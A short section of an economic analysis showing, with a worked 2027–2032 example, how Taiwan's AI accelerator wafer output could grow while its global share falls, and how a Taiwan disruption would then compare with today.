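### More chips from a smaller share

Taiwan can lose share and still make many more AI chips, because demand is growing fast. If companies need 100,000 accelerator wafers a month in 2027 and 200,000 in 2032, and Taiwan's share falls from 95% to 74%, its output would rise by 56%, from 95,000 to 148,000 wafers a month. With the same fall in share, Taiwan's output would shrink only if the world total grew by less than 28% over those five years.

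The number of accelerators that depend on Taiwan would therefore probably be higher in 2032 than today. But in the same example, production outside Taiwan would grow from about 5,000 wafers a month to 52,000, half of what the world needed in 2027. If an earthquake or blockade then stopped Taiwan's fabs, the world would lose more accelerators than it would now, but would have about ten times as much capacity left to make them.
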